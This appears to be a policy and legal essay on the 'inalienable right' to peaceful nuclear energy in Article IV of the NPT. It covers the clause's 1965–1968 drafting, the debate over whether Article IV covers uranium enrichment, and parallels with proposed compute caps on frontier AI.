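# Claimed rights to peaceful technology: from Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to AI

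## The nuclear bargain and the technologies in question

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and almost every state belongs to it. Most members have promised never to acquire such weapons. In exchange, they wanted a written assurance that they could still use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article IV calls this an "inalienable right". Governments have argued about the extent of that right ever since. The same problem arises whenever someone proposes to limit a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. Researchers have now proposed international limits on artificial intelligence (AI).

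### Who owes what under the treaty

The NPT divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Any other state, including India, which tested a device in 1974, can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The date is hard to change because an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear programmes.

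Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from handing nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them, and Article II bars the non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring them. Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. It also forbids any party to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless the material comes under inspection. The treaty itself therefore contains an export control, a fact often overlooked in later disputes over export controls.

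Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iranian members of parliament were debating this step in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The right to leave raises the stakes of every dispute over Article IV, since a state that thinks the bargain unfair can threaten to leave with whatever it has built while a member.

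The first of Article IV's two paragraphs is a saving clause, under which nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with articles I and II". In the second, the parties promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and each has "the right to participate" in it. Parties able to do so must also help develop peaceful uses elsewhere, taking into account the needs of poorer regions.

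Neither paragraph of Article IV mentions enrichment or any other particular technology. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, reads the first as recognising a right that states already held as sovereigns, without granting or enlarging it. On this reading, Article IV does not protect a secret programme or one aimed at weapons. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the U.S. State Department for 30 years, and the reading is convenient for a supplier state, but it fits the wording of a clause that begins with "nothing". The wording is less clear on whether the right includes enrichment and what happens to the right when a state cheats.

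### Safeguards and the fuel cycle

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They resemble a financial audit. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a plant operator divides the site into areas, records every quantity entering or leaving each one, and takes a physical inventory at intervals. The difference between the records and the inventory is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors verify the records independently and test whether ordinary measurement error could explain the difference.

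Inspectors work with a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for uranium enriched to 20% or more, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating these figures as the minimum for a weapon and notes that the U.S. Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Inspectors have to visit often enough that a state could not divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections from an agency that is already short of money.

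An audit of declared material can miss a plant that nobody declared. Many states have therefore also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them had additional protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA has concluded for far fewer states that no material was diverted and no activity was hidden. The EU (2026), in a statement to the IAEA's board, put the number at 75. In 2025 the agency could not reach a conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities in Iran.

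The nuclear-weapon states have none of these obligations. Other governments complained during the negotiations that inspection would handicap their civilian industries, and in December 1967 the United States offered to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection except those with "direct national security significance". The other four nuclear-weapon states later made voluntary arrangements too.

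The inspectors follow the fuel cycle. *Stages of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists its steps: miners extract uranium ore, and plants concentrate it, convert it to a gas, enrich it and make it into fuel. After use in a reactor, the fuel is stored, possibly reprocessed, and disposed of. Enrichment and reprocessing can yield bomb material, because enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 and reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel. The IAEA puts more verification effort into both, particularly where a state could reach a weapon quickly, but Article IV does not distinguish them from the other steps.

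### Why enrichment is the hard case

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapon designers prefer 90% or more. Operators usually raise this share with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium compound at 50,000 revolutions a minute or faster so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outward. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators connect hundreds or thousands together. The same machines can make both reactor fuel and bomb material.

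Engineers measure the effort in separative work. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) sets out the arithmetic. A plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns out a mass P of enriched product and a mass W of depleted waste, the "tails". If x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream, then conservation of matter gives two equations:

F = P + W

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)

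A value function assigns each kilogram a worth according to its purity:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. The separative work S is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

S = P·V(x(P)) + W·V(x(W)) − F·V(x(F))

The result is in kilograms, and one kilogram is one separative work unit. For a given technology, the energy and equipment needed are proportional to S.

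Producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails at 0.3%, requires 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass, then subtracting the feed's value from the combined value of the product and tails, gives about 193 separative work units.

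To see where in the process that work falls, suppose the operator pauses at lower levels on the way up, keeping the tails at 0.3% throughout. One kilogram at 90% requires 28 kg at 3.5%, and each of those costs 4.34 units to make, or 121.6 in all. The same calculation for the higher levels gives:

| Enrichment level | Uranium still in process, per kg of final product | Work already done (units) | Share of the total |
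|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 3.5% | 28 kg | 121.6 | 63% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174.5 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188.4 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 192.9 | 100% |

Almost two thirds of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade (90% uranium-235) is done by the time it is ordinary reactor fuel (3.5%). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's explainer *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) illustrates this by counting atoms. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5%, the plant must remove 860 atoms of uranium-238. Removing another 105 brings the uranium to 20%, and removing only 27 more brings it to roughly weapon grade.

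The exact shares depend slightly on the assumptions. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren takes 5% as the fuel level and 93% as the target, and finds that 71% of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 5%.

Any rule therefore leaves a short breakout time, the time a state would need to go from permitted activity to a prohibited result if it stopped complying. A plant just large enough to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity at 90% in a year would need only four and a half months if it started with 3.5% fuel (about 780 kg). Starting from 20% would take five weeks, and from 60% about nine days. These theoretical figures leave out the time to rearrange the centrifuges and the time to build the bomb itself, which Holdren puts at anywhere from a month to a year.

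The size of civilian enrichment plants makes the problem worse. A large power reactor uses about 20,000 kg of 5% enriched uranium fuel a year, and by Holdren's estimate the centrifuges that supply it could instead enrich enough uranium for some 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design. Even a state with the peaceful aim of making its own fuel for one reactor therefore needs a plant with far more capacity than a small arsenal would require. Inspectors can detect a switch to enriching uranium for weapons, but they cannot make the remaining work take longer.

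### Frontier AI, compute and caps

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). A compute cap limits the operations used to train a model, or the AI chips a state or company may hold or use.

Most proposals for international limits on AI focus on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of measures and finds that the proposed agreements rely largely on controlling hardware. They often set a compute threshold, above which a violation becomes possible and all activity needs checking. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the earlier case for focusing on hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, and copies are very hard to get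 back. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to ship them and inspectors can count them. Large-scale training is also detectable because it takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Finally, only a few companies control key steps in chip production. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

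Some of the drafts clearly resemble the nuclear model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of states locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use, while training runs below a set threshold would need no approval. This is roughly material accountancy with chips in place of uranium. The comparison is limited because uranium enriched to 90 percent stays the same from year to year, whereas better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Sastry and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of their own approach. A cap in FLOP would therefore need regular revision, and whoever revised it would each time be deciding again what other states may build.

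### Three different claims of right

A government that invokes a right to a technology may be claiming one of several things, and it helps to keep them apart.

The most modest claimed right is a freedom to develop, which is the basic form of the peaceful-use right. A state may do the research, build the plants and use the results for non-military purposes, even though the technology could also have military uses. Other states need only refrain from forbidding or obstructing this. The model is the first paragraph of Article IV.

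A right of access goes beyond the freedom to develop a technology, because it requires states that hold the technology to supply it, or at least not to block its supply. Developing countries have based this claim on the "fullest possible exchange" in Article IV's second paragraph, arguing that it entitles them to the whole fuel cycle. Goodman replies that the paragraph obliges nobody to provide any specific technology, and that the United States made clear during the negotiations that its export controls would stand. A state can have the freedom without the access if, for example, it is entitled to build centrifuges but no one will sell it the parts.

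Another claimed right is to take part in making the rules. Article IV gives parties a "right to participate" in the exchange of technology, but not in decisions about the rules. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment to the NPT, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate nuclear export controls beyond what the treaty requires, writes its own guidelines. A government might accept a limit it had helped to draft but reject the same limit if others imposed it.

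Each claim would conflict with a different kind of AI policy. A worldwide cap on training runs restricts the freedom to develop, even if everyone can buy chips. An export control on chips denies access but leaves that freedom formally intact. If a few chip-producing states set a cap among themselves, they might conflict mainly with the claim to a say, and could perhaps answer it by including more states in the decision. Governments seldom label their claims this clearly, and "right" can change meaning within a single speech. The questions for the cases are therefore what states demand when they claim a right to a peaceful technology, whether they are already demanding it for AI, and whether an agreement that granted the demand could still keep a compute cap in force.

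## How the "inalienable right" clause was written, 1965–1968

The states that negotiated the NPT argued for months about whether countries with nuclear technology must share it, and much less about the freedom to develop it. Most of the talks took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee and drafted the treaty largely in private, while other members proposed changes. Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) traces Article IV through its drafts. Shaker served on the Egyptian delegation at the time and sympathizes with the countries that wanted more help than they got. The U.S. Department of State's declassified official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, covers the American side.

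### From the 1965 drafts to August 1967

The United States submitted a draft treaty on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own on 24 September. Neither draft contained an article on peaceful use. The two governments mainly disagreed about whether NATO could give West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons. That November the UN General Assembly adopted principles for the negotiation, including an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Shaker treats Article IV as an application of this principle, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons should get something in return.

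Some of the countries most worried about losing out were rich. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told parliament in April 1967 that his country would accept nothing that hindered the peaceful use of nuclear energy, because its future as a modern industrial state depended on that use. West Germany and Switzerland also feared missing out on the civilian by-products of weapons research. Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, called the industrial by-products "infinitesimal", and Sweden reported that its reactor work did not suffer without them. The treaty's preamble nevertheless affirms that such by-products should be available to all parties.

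On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen submitted identical drafts in which Article IV was a single paragraph. It opened with the clause on the "inalienable right", and no later draft changed its wording. The two superpowers therefore included the right in their first joint offer, rather than conceding it to developing countries during the bargaining over the text.

The rest of the paragraph gave the parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information and a right to contribute to the further development of peaceful uses. The right to contribute was of little use to countries that wanted help. The British minister Fred Mulley later said that the August version "had only negative force", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968).

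The clause had two qualifications from the start, "without discrimination" and "in conformity with Articles I and II". Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality" but did not press its proposal after Canada replied that "without discrimination" already meant the same thing. Article III, which was to cover inspection, was still blank in August because Washington and Moscow could not agree on it. That may be why the clause does not also make the right depend on Article III. This omission matters in the later legal argument over violators.

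### Mexico's proposed duty to help

In September 1967 Mexico proposed separating the right from the provisions on exchange and assistance, and rewriting those provisions. A U.S. Department of State telegram from Geneva reproduces the Mexican text. The table shows it beside the article that states eventually adopted.

| Element | Mexico's proposal, September 1967 | Article IV as adopted, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
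| Exchange | Parties "have the right to participate" | Parties "undertake to facilitate, and have the right to participate in" it |
| What they exchange | Scientific and technological information | Equipment, materials, and scientific and technological information |
| Strength of the obligation to help | Parties able to help "have the duty to contribute, according to their ability" | Parties able to help "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
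| What the help is for | "Production, industries, and other applications" of nuclear energy | "Applications of nuclear energy" |
| Who should benefit | Especially non-nuclear-weapon states | Especially non-nuclear-weapon states party to the treaty, with consideration for developing areas |

Mexico's delegate wanted a "true legal obligation" but conceded that it would be "imperfect and general" and that its practical effect would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. The phrase "according to their ability" also allowed for legal obstacles, because private owners held patents on much of the knowledge.

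Even this worried the supplier countries. Canada feared that the word "duty" would oblige suppliers to meet every request. Britain was concerned that some countries would expect "to receive for nothing what other countries have worked hard to produce". The United States shared Mexico's aims but thought the wording might create too broad an obligation.

The co-chairmen agreed on a softer version before the end of 1967. According to the U.S. Department of State history, Moscow refused to submit it until the co-chairmen had settled the inspection article, so it did not appear until the drafts of 18 January 1968. These drafts kept Mexico's division of the article into two paragraphs and its preference for non-nuclear-weapon states, but replaced the duty to contribute with "shall also co-operate in contributing". Shaker agrees with an earlier commentator that this wording is weaker than even a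 plain obligation to contribute. It is hard to say what a state would have to refuse to do to violate it.

Mulley welcomed the new paragraph as a "positive obligation", but in the General Assembly that May, India denied that it created any binding commitment, and South Africa called it hardly adequate. Belgium, which had an advanced nuclear industry, warned that without real co-operation the treaty would extend the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states to civilian life, which would eventually call the treaty into question.

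### Attempts to name the technology or guarantee supply

Spain had no seat on the committee, but on 8 February 1968 it sent the co-chairmen a memorandum about the exchange of information. It wanted the text to refer specifically to "the entire technology of reactors and fuels". This came closer than any other amendment on peaceful energy to naming the fuel cycle, and it would have given states a much stronger basis for requesting enrichment technology. The co-chairmen did not adopt it, and the final article refers only to "scientific and technological information".

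Italy was more concerned about fuel. It had little coal or oil, and most of its reactors followed American designs that used enriched uranium, a fuel whose supply the United States dominated. In August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear-weapon states transfer fixed amounts of fissile material to the others at a reduced price, with part of the proceeds going to a UN development fund. Delegates praised the plan, but the committee never seriously examined it. On 20 February 1968 Italy proposed an amendment, a new paragraph to assure the supply of nuclear material and equipment for peaceful purposes. Its delegate argued that the good intentions in Article IV would mean little unless states could rely on that supply at all times.

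Italy's amendment won wide support, including from India, Pakistan and Tanzania. The United States replied that the paragraph on co-operation already covered the supply of materials, and that Article III barred inspectors from hampering international exchange. This reply conveniently allowed the United States to accept the amendment's aim without accepting a separate obligation to deliver anything.

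Nigeria tried to fix the same weakness differently, by having parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange rather than merely have a right to participate in it. Its delegate pointed out that a right to participate is worth little if the countries with something to share don't have to take part. The United States at first saw no need for the change and argued that a clause of this kind could only create a general obligation.

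The joint draft of 11 March 1968 strengthened the disarmament and review provisions but did not change Article IV. When Yugoslavia asked in April for a fuller statement of the nuclear powers' obligations, William Foster, who headed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that the article already contained a commitment to co-operate. He added that time was short and only a consensus text would work. The United States wanted states to sign before a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states could meet in August and raise demands that neither superpower would accept.

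The General Assembly was harder to manage. Mexico suggested on 16 May that the text should include a "right to access" beside the right to participate. The co-chairmen did not accept those words, but on 31 May they presented a final text that went part of the way to meet several critics:

- Nigeria got "undertake to facilitate", although the text kept the right to participate as well.
- Italy got the words "equipment" and "materials", but no assurance of supply.
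- Chile got a reference to the needs of developing areas.

The American representative described the result as both a right of the non-nuclear powers and a "commitment to action" by states able to help. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) lists American efforts to prevent Mexico's late amendments as partly unsuccessful.

A UN resolution commending the treaty used stronger language on supply than the treaty did. The General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968) records that Finland presented a revised version on 29 May. Its preamble expressed the conviction that all signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials, as well as equipment for the "processing, use and production" of such material. On an ordinary reading, processing equipment includes an enrichment plant. Finland's delegate added that the resolution would have an important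 bearing on how states carried out the treaty. But a conviction stated in the preamble to a General Assembly resolution does not bind suppliers, and the co-chairmen could have put a binding promise in the article they were revising that same week if they had wanted one. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 12 June with 95 votes in favour.

### American assurances about enrichment

No version of Article IV mentioned enrichment, but American officials addressed it elsewhere. In May 1968 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, told the other delegations that the treaty did not ask any country to accept technological dependence. Foster was more specific in July, when he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that neither uranium enrichment nor the stockpiling of fissile material for a peaceful programme would violate Article II, provided that both were under safeguards. He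 added that safeguards would not by themselves prove compliance, because the purpose of an activity also mattered.

Foster's answer is strong evidence that the United States did not think the treaty banned enrichment. It is weaker evidence that states generally agreed Article IV protects enrichment, because he was explaining what Article II prohibits and was addressing his own country's legislature after the text was final. His answer also did not entitle any state to American help.

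The assurance had little practical effect in 1968. Only the five nuclear-weapon states were producing enriched uranium, and they kept their methods secret, so the freedom to enrich was theoretical for nearly every other country. This began to change in March 1970, when West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain signed an agreement to develop centrifuges together.

As the General Assembly neared its vote on the treaty, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", in the words of a document described by the National Security Archive. The country could build the capacity to make weapon material while remaining a member, then leave and produce bombs openly. The analyst proposed that the United States keep a presence around the world so that vulnerable countries would feel less pressure to arm, and did not think that better drafting would remove the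 risk.

American officials were much more guarded about supply. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told senators that states need co-operate only as far as they were in a position to, and that they might expect something in return. The commission also stated that Article IV would not oblige the United States to meet every request, and would not override its Atomic Energy Act or remove its discretion over whom to help. Foster had already considered using that discretion against Brazil, which attacked the draft treaty a week after the co-chairmen submitted it in August 1967. He advised Washington to warn Brazil that such an attack would put American nuclear co-operation in question, but Washington decided that a harsh response might only harden Brazil's position.

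### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Brazil's main complaint concerned peaceful nuclear explosions, which are nuclear blasts used for engineering, for example to dig a canal or release natural gas from rock. The technology has since almost disappeared, but in the 1960s it looked like a serious industry. In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission quoted $600,000 for a device with the power of two million tons of TNT, when the same amount of TNT would have cost about $200 million.

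Brazil wanted the freedom to build peaceful nuclear explosives itself. In October 1967, and again in February 1968, it proposed exempting them from the prohibitions in Articles I and II and adding a right to develop them to Article IV. Its officials told Washington that Brazil accepted the aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but did not accept losing a technology. India also resisted giving up the right to make these explosives. Its position is harder to take at face value because American documents record that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of producing nuclear weapons.

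The co-chairmen refused. Sudan's delegate, Mr. Fakhreddine, gave the reasons in the General Assembly on 29 May 1968. He said that the materials and technology for a peaceful nuclear explosive are basically the same as those for a weapon. Inspection would not remove the danger, because a state could withdraw from the treaty, and any state that did would quite likely have decided it needed nuclear weapons. If it already had peaceful explosives, it could then quickly convert its programme to weapons, after reassuring its rivals for years.

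Much of this reasoning also applies to enrichment, but the treaty bans peaceful nuclear explosives and does not ban enrichment plants. The two differ technically, because a nuclear explosive can already be used as a bomb, while the owner of an enrichment plant still has to make the material and then the weapon. Politics probably mattered too. Few states could expect to build nuclear explosives for excavation, but many hoped to build reactors, and a ban on enrichment would have confirmed their dependence on the nuclear-weapon states for fuel.

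The treaty offered non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions instead of the devices themselves. The United States had proposed in March 1967 that nuclear-weapon states carry out explosions for others while keeping control of the device. The August drafts mentioned the idea only in the preamble. Mexico asked for a separate article under which the nuclear-weapon states "shall provide adequate means and facilities" to make the benefits available. Britain objected that it had no such technology and could not meet the obligation. Article V therefore requires each party only to "take appropriate measures to ensure" that any potential benefits become available. The price must be as low as possible and exclude research and development. Non-nuclear-weapon states could obtain the service through an international body or by direct agreement with a nuclear-weapon state. Sweden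 wanted to remove the option of direct agreements because it feared that unsupervised deals would undermine a future test ban, but the United States insisted on keeping it.

No non-nuclear-weapon state ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V. The IAEA held five technical panels on the subject between 1970 and 1976, and Egypt suggested using explosions to channel Mediterranean water into the Qattara Depression, a basin in its western desert. But the United States carried out no peaceful explosions after 1973, having found conventional methods preferable on economic, environmental and political grounds. The Soviet Union continued for longer, mostly for work inside its own borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions, and in 2000 the NPT parties agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban.

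The states that gave up the devices thus got nothing in exchange, though there turned out to be little to get. India, which stayed outside the treaty, carried out an explosion in May 1974 and called it a peaceful experiment, though Shaker puts "peaceful" in quotation marks.

### What the negotiators settled and what they left open

The non-nuclear-weapon states met in Geneva in August and September 1968, soon after the treaty opened for signature. Spain complained that keeping the enrichment process secret went against the spirit of Article IV. Switzerland asked for effective access to secret technology, especially enrichment. The conference settled for inviting the nuclear-weapon states to tell the IAEA from time to time whether they could declassify anything. These governments would have had little reason to ask for enrichment technology again so soon, or to accept so little, if they had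 believed that Article IV already entitled them to it.

The record is fairly clear that there was no agreement on a strong duty to supply, which counts against reading Article IV as an obligation to hand over a particular plant. Mexico sought a legal duty to help and later a right of access, Italy sought assured deliveries, and Spain sought the whole technology of reactors and fuels. Each got weaker wording or none. The record is just as clear that non-nuclear-weapon states may not make nuclear explosives for any purpose, since Brazil proposed an exception and the co-chairmen rejected it.

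The negotiators deliberately left vague how much help suppliers owed. An exact duty would have driven away the countries expected to pay for it, but without any duty the treaty would have lost votes among the countries expected to give up the bomb. American officials were similarly vague about fuel supply in 1968. Belgium belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear community, which had to negotiate an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Belgium asked for assurance that American fuel deliveries would continue if those negotiations failed, and the Netherlands also wanted a clear statement. The State Department considered mentioning the inspection agreement in a letter to Euratom about fuel supply, then left it out and told its mission in Brussels that a "precise formulation" was neither necessary nor useful.

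The drafters neither wrote enrichment into Article IV nor excluded it, and the clearest statement that safeguarded enrichment was lawful came from one government's testimony. They also made the right depend on conformity with Articles I and II, but did not specify who would judge whether a state had conformed or what would happen to the right if it had not.

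## Whether Article IV covers enrichment, and whether violators lose the right

Article IV does not mention enrichment, and governments and specialists interpret it in three ways. Iran, some international lawyers and the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) think the article protects the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. The NAM is a group of about 120 mostly developing states that negotiates jointly at NPT conferences. Goodman and others think the treaty permits enrichment under inspection but does not make it a right. The current American government and several American non-proliferation specialists deny that there is any right to enrich.

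The difference matters once a state objects to another's enrichment plant. If enrichment is a right, other states must not interfere with it, and pressure to stop it may break the treaty. If it is only permitted, they may refuse to sell the parts, bargain for a halt or impose sanctions, within the limits of ordinary law. If the treaty does not protect it at all, a state that agrees to stop enriching gives up nothing the treaty promised.

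### A right to the whole fuel cycle

In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), a working paper for an NPT preparatory meeting, Iran claimed a right to every peaceful nuclear activity, including enrichment and reprocessing. It wanted the parties to declare that sensitivity is not a ground under the treaty for prohibiting the use or transfer of peaceful nuclear technology. Before the review conference of April and May 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna argued in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026) that hampering the right even in part is a material breach of the treaty. At the conference, the Iranian ambassador Najafi (2026) called a full national fuel cycle an "inherent right" and the American demand to abandon it unlawful. The Non-Aligned Movement (2026) also reaffirmed a "sovereign right to develop the full national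 fuel cycle", although few of its members enrich uranium.

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, gives this reading its best legal defence in *Fundamental State Rights* (Singh, Joyner and Roscini, 2016), a journal issue he co-edited. He starts from the words "research, production and use of nuclear energy". The most common power reactors run on enriched uranium, so on a plain reading the right to produce nuclear energy includes making their fuel. He is also persuaded by the Iranian argument that a right to nuclear energy would mean little if it excluded something a self-sufficient programme needs.

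In a 2011 debate, which the Carnegie Endowment summarized in *Decoding the NPT* (2011), Joyner added the Lotus principle. This principle, from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, holds that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. It is good support for a freedom to enrich, but it does not show that anyone else has a duty to respect that freedom. For that, Joyner turns to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that if one party has a right to act, all others have a duty not to prevent it. On this view, other states and international organisations must not seriously prejudice a state's peaceful nuclear programme.

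Joyner also argues that the right has become customary law because the parties have repeated the text of Article IV for decades without dissent. This would extend the right to states outside the treaty. But the parties dispute what the text means, so their repeating it is poor evidence that they agree on enrichment. Joyner notes that they have not agreed on the right's scope.

He sees a narrower duty on suppliers than many of the governments that share his reading do. He says a duty to trade freely in nuclear technology "seems excessive" and suggests only that suppliers may not restrict access to normal markets by arbitrary or unreasonable means.

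### Permission without a named right

On consecutive days in August 2025, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Goodman's practitioner's guide to misconceptions about the NPT and an article by two of his critics, Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), titled *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. In March 2026, Goodman cited his critics' article for the point that the treaty establishes no explicit right to any specific technology, and added that it generally permits enrichment and reprocessing if states do not use them to make weapons.

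In Goodman's view, the prohibitions and requirements in Articles I, II and III determine whether a particular plant is lawful, and Article IV adds little. Activities under IAEA inspection are presumed peaceful, but a state that diverts material or works in secret loses that presumption.

American officials once took a similar position. Ford (2005), then a senior State Department official, told the 2005 review conference in *NPT Article IV* that the treaty was "silent" on whether compliant states have a right to the full fuel cycle. He used this silence to defend the suppliers' discretion, and proposed that they sell enrichment equipment only to compliant states that already had full-scale plants.

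### No right to make nuclear fuel

Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, and Sharon Squassoni note that the treaty does not mention a right to make fuel. Their more important argument is that inspectors still cannot reliably guard against the diversion of enrichment to bomb-making, since a country that makes nuclear fuel could make bombs within weeks or months. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which American officials and Manhattan Project experts wrote in 1946 on the control of atomic energy, had already concluded that enrichment was too close to bomb-making for inspection to be a reliable safeguard.

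Sokolski and George Perkovich had turned this into a legal argument twenty years earlier, in work that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) summarized. They argued that states may use nuclear energy only in conformity with the treaty's restrictions, which include safeguards that prevent diversion, so the treaty cannot protect an activity that nobody can safeguard.

Ford made a more cautious claim after leaving government. In *Misinterpreting the NPT* (Ford, 2011), his contribution to the debate with Joyner, he argued that Article IV can be read as giving a right only to technology that inspectors can adequately safeguard. He called this reading "legally available" but did not think a lawyer had to accept it. He pointed out that Article IV refers to the production of nuclear "energy", which could mean generating power without making the fuel.

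The American position has changed repeatedly. In a covering note to the article he wrote with Squassoni, Sokolski concedes that senior officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama publicly accepted an Iranian right to make fuel, which he calls "dead wrong". By July 2025, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States was asserting that Article IV does not include enrichment. Sokolski reports in *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong* that the American representative Christopher Yeaw called Iran's right "imaginary" at the review conference on 29 April 2026. But in his prepared speech that day, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026), Yeaw avoided the question and accused Iran of violating Article III. Two weeks later President Trump said that Iran could enrich after a moratorium.

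### Applying the rules of treaty interpretation

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter gives the words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and takes account of the parties' later agreements and practice. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use the drafting record to confirm that reading, or to determine the meaning if it is still ambiguous or absurd. The convention came a year after the NPT and the United States never ratified it, but governments and courts generally treat these rules as customary law.

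The words of Article IV alone do not settle whether it covers enrichment. "Production" of nuclear energy could include making the fuel or mean only generating power. Joyner's reading is perhaps more natural for a country that mines its own uranium and wants to run the whole industry, and Ford's for a country that buys its fuel abroad, as most do.

The context, especially Article III, helps more. Article III requires inspectors to follow nuclear material whether a state is producing, processing or using it, and forbids them to hamper trade in equipment for the "processing, use or production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". These provisions assume that a non-nuclear-weapon state can produce nuclear material peacefully, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that making fuel falls outside peaceful use. They do give Sokolski and Perkovich a reason to insist on effective inspection.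 Goldston (2025), in *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, agrees that such verification is required and very difficult, but reports that most IAEA members take Article IV to include enrichment. Still, Article III's remedy for the danger of diversion is inspection, and it does not exempt enrichment plants from inspection on the ground that states should not have them.

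The treaty's purpose does little to settle whether Article IV covers enrichment, because the two sides disagree about what that purpose is. Joyner treats non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use as three pillars, presumptively equal. Ford replies that American diplomats invented the phrase "three pillars" only in the 1980s, to draw attention away from disarmament, and that the General Assembly's original mandate for the negotiators did not mention peaceful use. Ford's argument is stronger, and I expect most readers of the mandate to agree, but a treaty mainly about preventing the spread of nuclear weapons can still leave its parties free to enrich.

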